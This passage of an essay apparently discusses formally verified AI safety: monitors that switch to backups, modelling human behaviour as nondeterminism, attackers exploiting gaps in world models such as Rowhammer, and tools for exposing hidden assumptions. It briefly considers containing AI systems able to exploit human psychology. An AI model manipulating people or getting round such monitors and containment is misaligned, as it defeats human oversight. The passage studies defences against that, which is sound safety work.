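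Ammann's other defence is a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) likewise proposes that agents learn models which people can analyse formally, and that they detect and correct deviations as they go. Monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, since the guarantee is relative to the model and the monitor tests the model. One commenter on Ammann's reply disagrees, calling monitoring an excellent idea but pointless if there really were a guarantee. The backup must not depend on whatever has just failed. For example, starting a second pump when the first fails achieves nothing if a power cut has stopped both.

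### People and adversaries

A modeller can measure a pump and expect it to behave in much the same way next year, but people change their behaviour, sometimes because of the system that someone is trying to prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without any help from its test driver. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, so the test does not show that the car will fail less than once in a million miles in future traffic.

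They propose modelling people by nondeterminism. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. The usefulness of this approach depends on the size of the set. If pedestrians may step into the road at any moment, a car can hardly pass a busy pavement at normal speed. If the model assumes that they cross only at crossings, the car can drive normally, but the proof then depends on an assumption that pedestrians break every day.

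Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains, and that it is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people whose actions do not average out. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots. Ammann's reply also lists AI systems that can exploit human psychology among those the approach should contain, so another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Ammann's answer would presumably be to keep such a system away from people and release only verified solutions to well-defined problems. This restricts the system's uses and adds the assumption that nobody connects it to anything else.

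Adversaries deliberately look for whatever the world model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Most proofs about software assume that reading one memory location changes no other, a frame axiom that hardware does not always satisfy. Verified software can still be very hard to attack. Ammann points out that seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Adding the electrical behaviour of memory to the world model would prevent attackers from exploiting that omission, but they would then look for others.

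### Lists that nobody reads

The Ariane 5 engineers had so much documentation that it helped to hide the one assumption that mattered. A library of world models could easily have the same problem. If a hospital's model uses 200 components with ten declared influences each, a reviewer has 2,000 entries to read, most of them obvious and harmless. There are also 19,900 pairs of components that might share a cause.

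A program can do most of the comparing and report only the influences that two supposedly independent components share. This list could still be long, because nearly everything in a hospital depends on electricity, room temperature and the same few staff. The program could therefore rank the entries by how much they affect the result. For the pumps, it would recalculate the probability with each shared influence included, and the power supply would come first because it changes the answer by a factor of 100. Somebody would also have to declare an estimate of how often each influence causes a failure, because the ranking depends on it.

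Ammann expects this part of the work to become more important as AI systems take over writing proofs. People will then have to trust the safety specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. One way to test these tools would be to remove known influences, such as the pumps' power supply, from finished models and count how many of the gaps reviewers notice with and without the tools.
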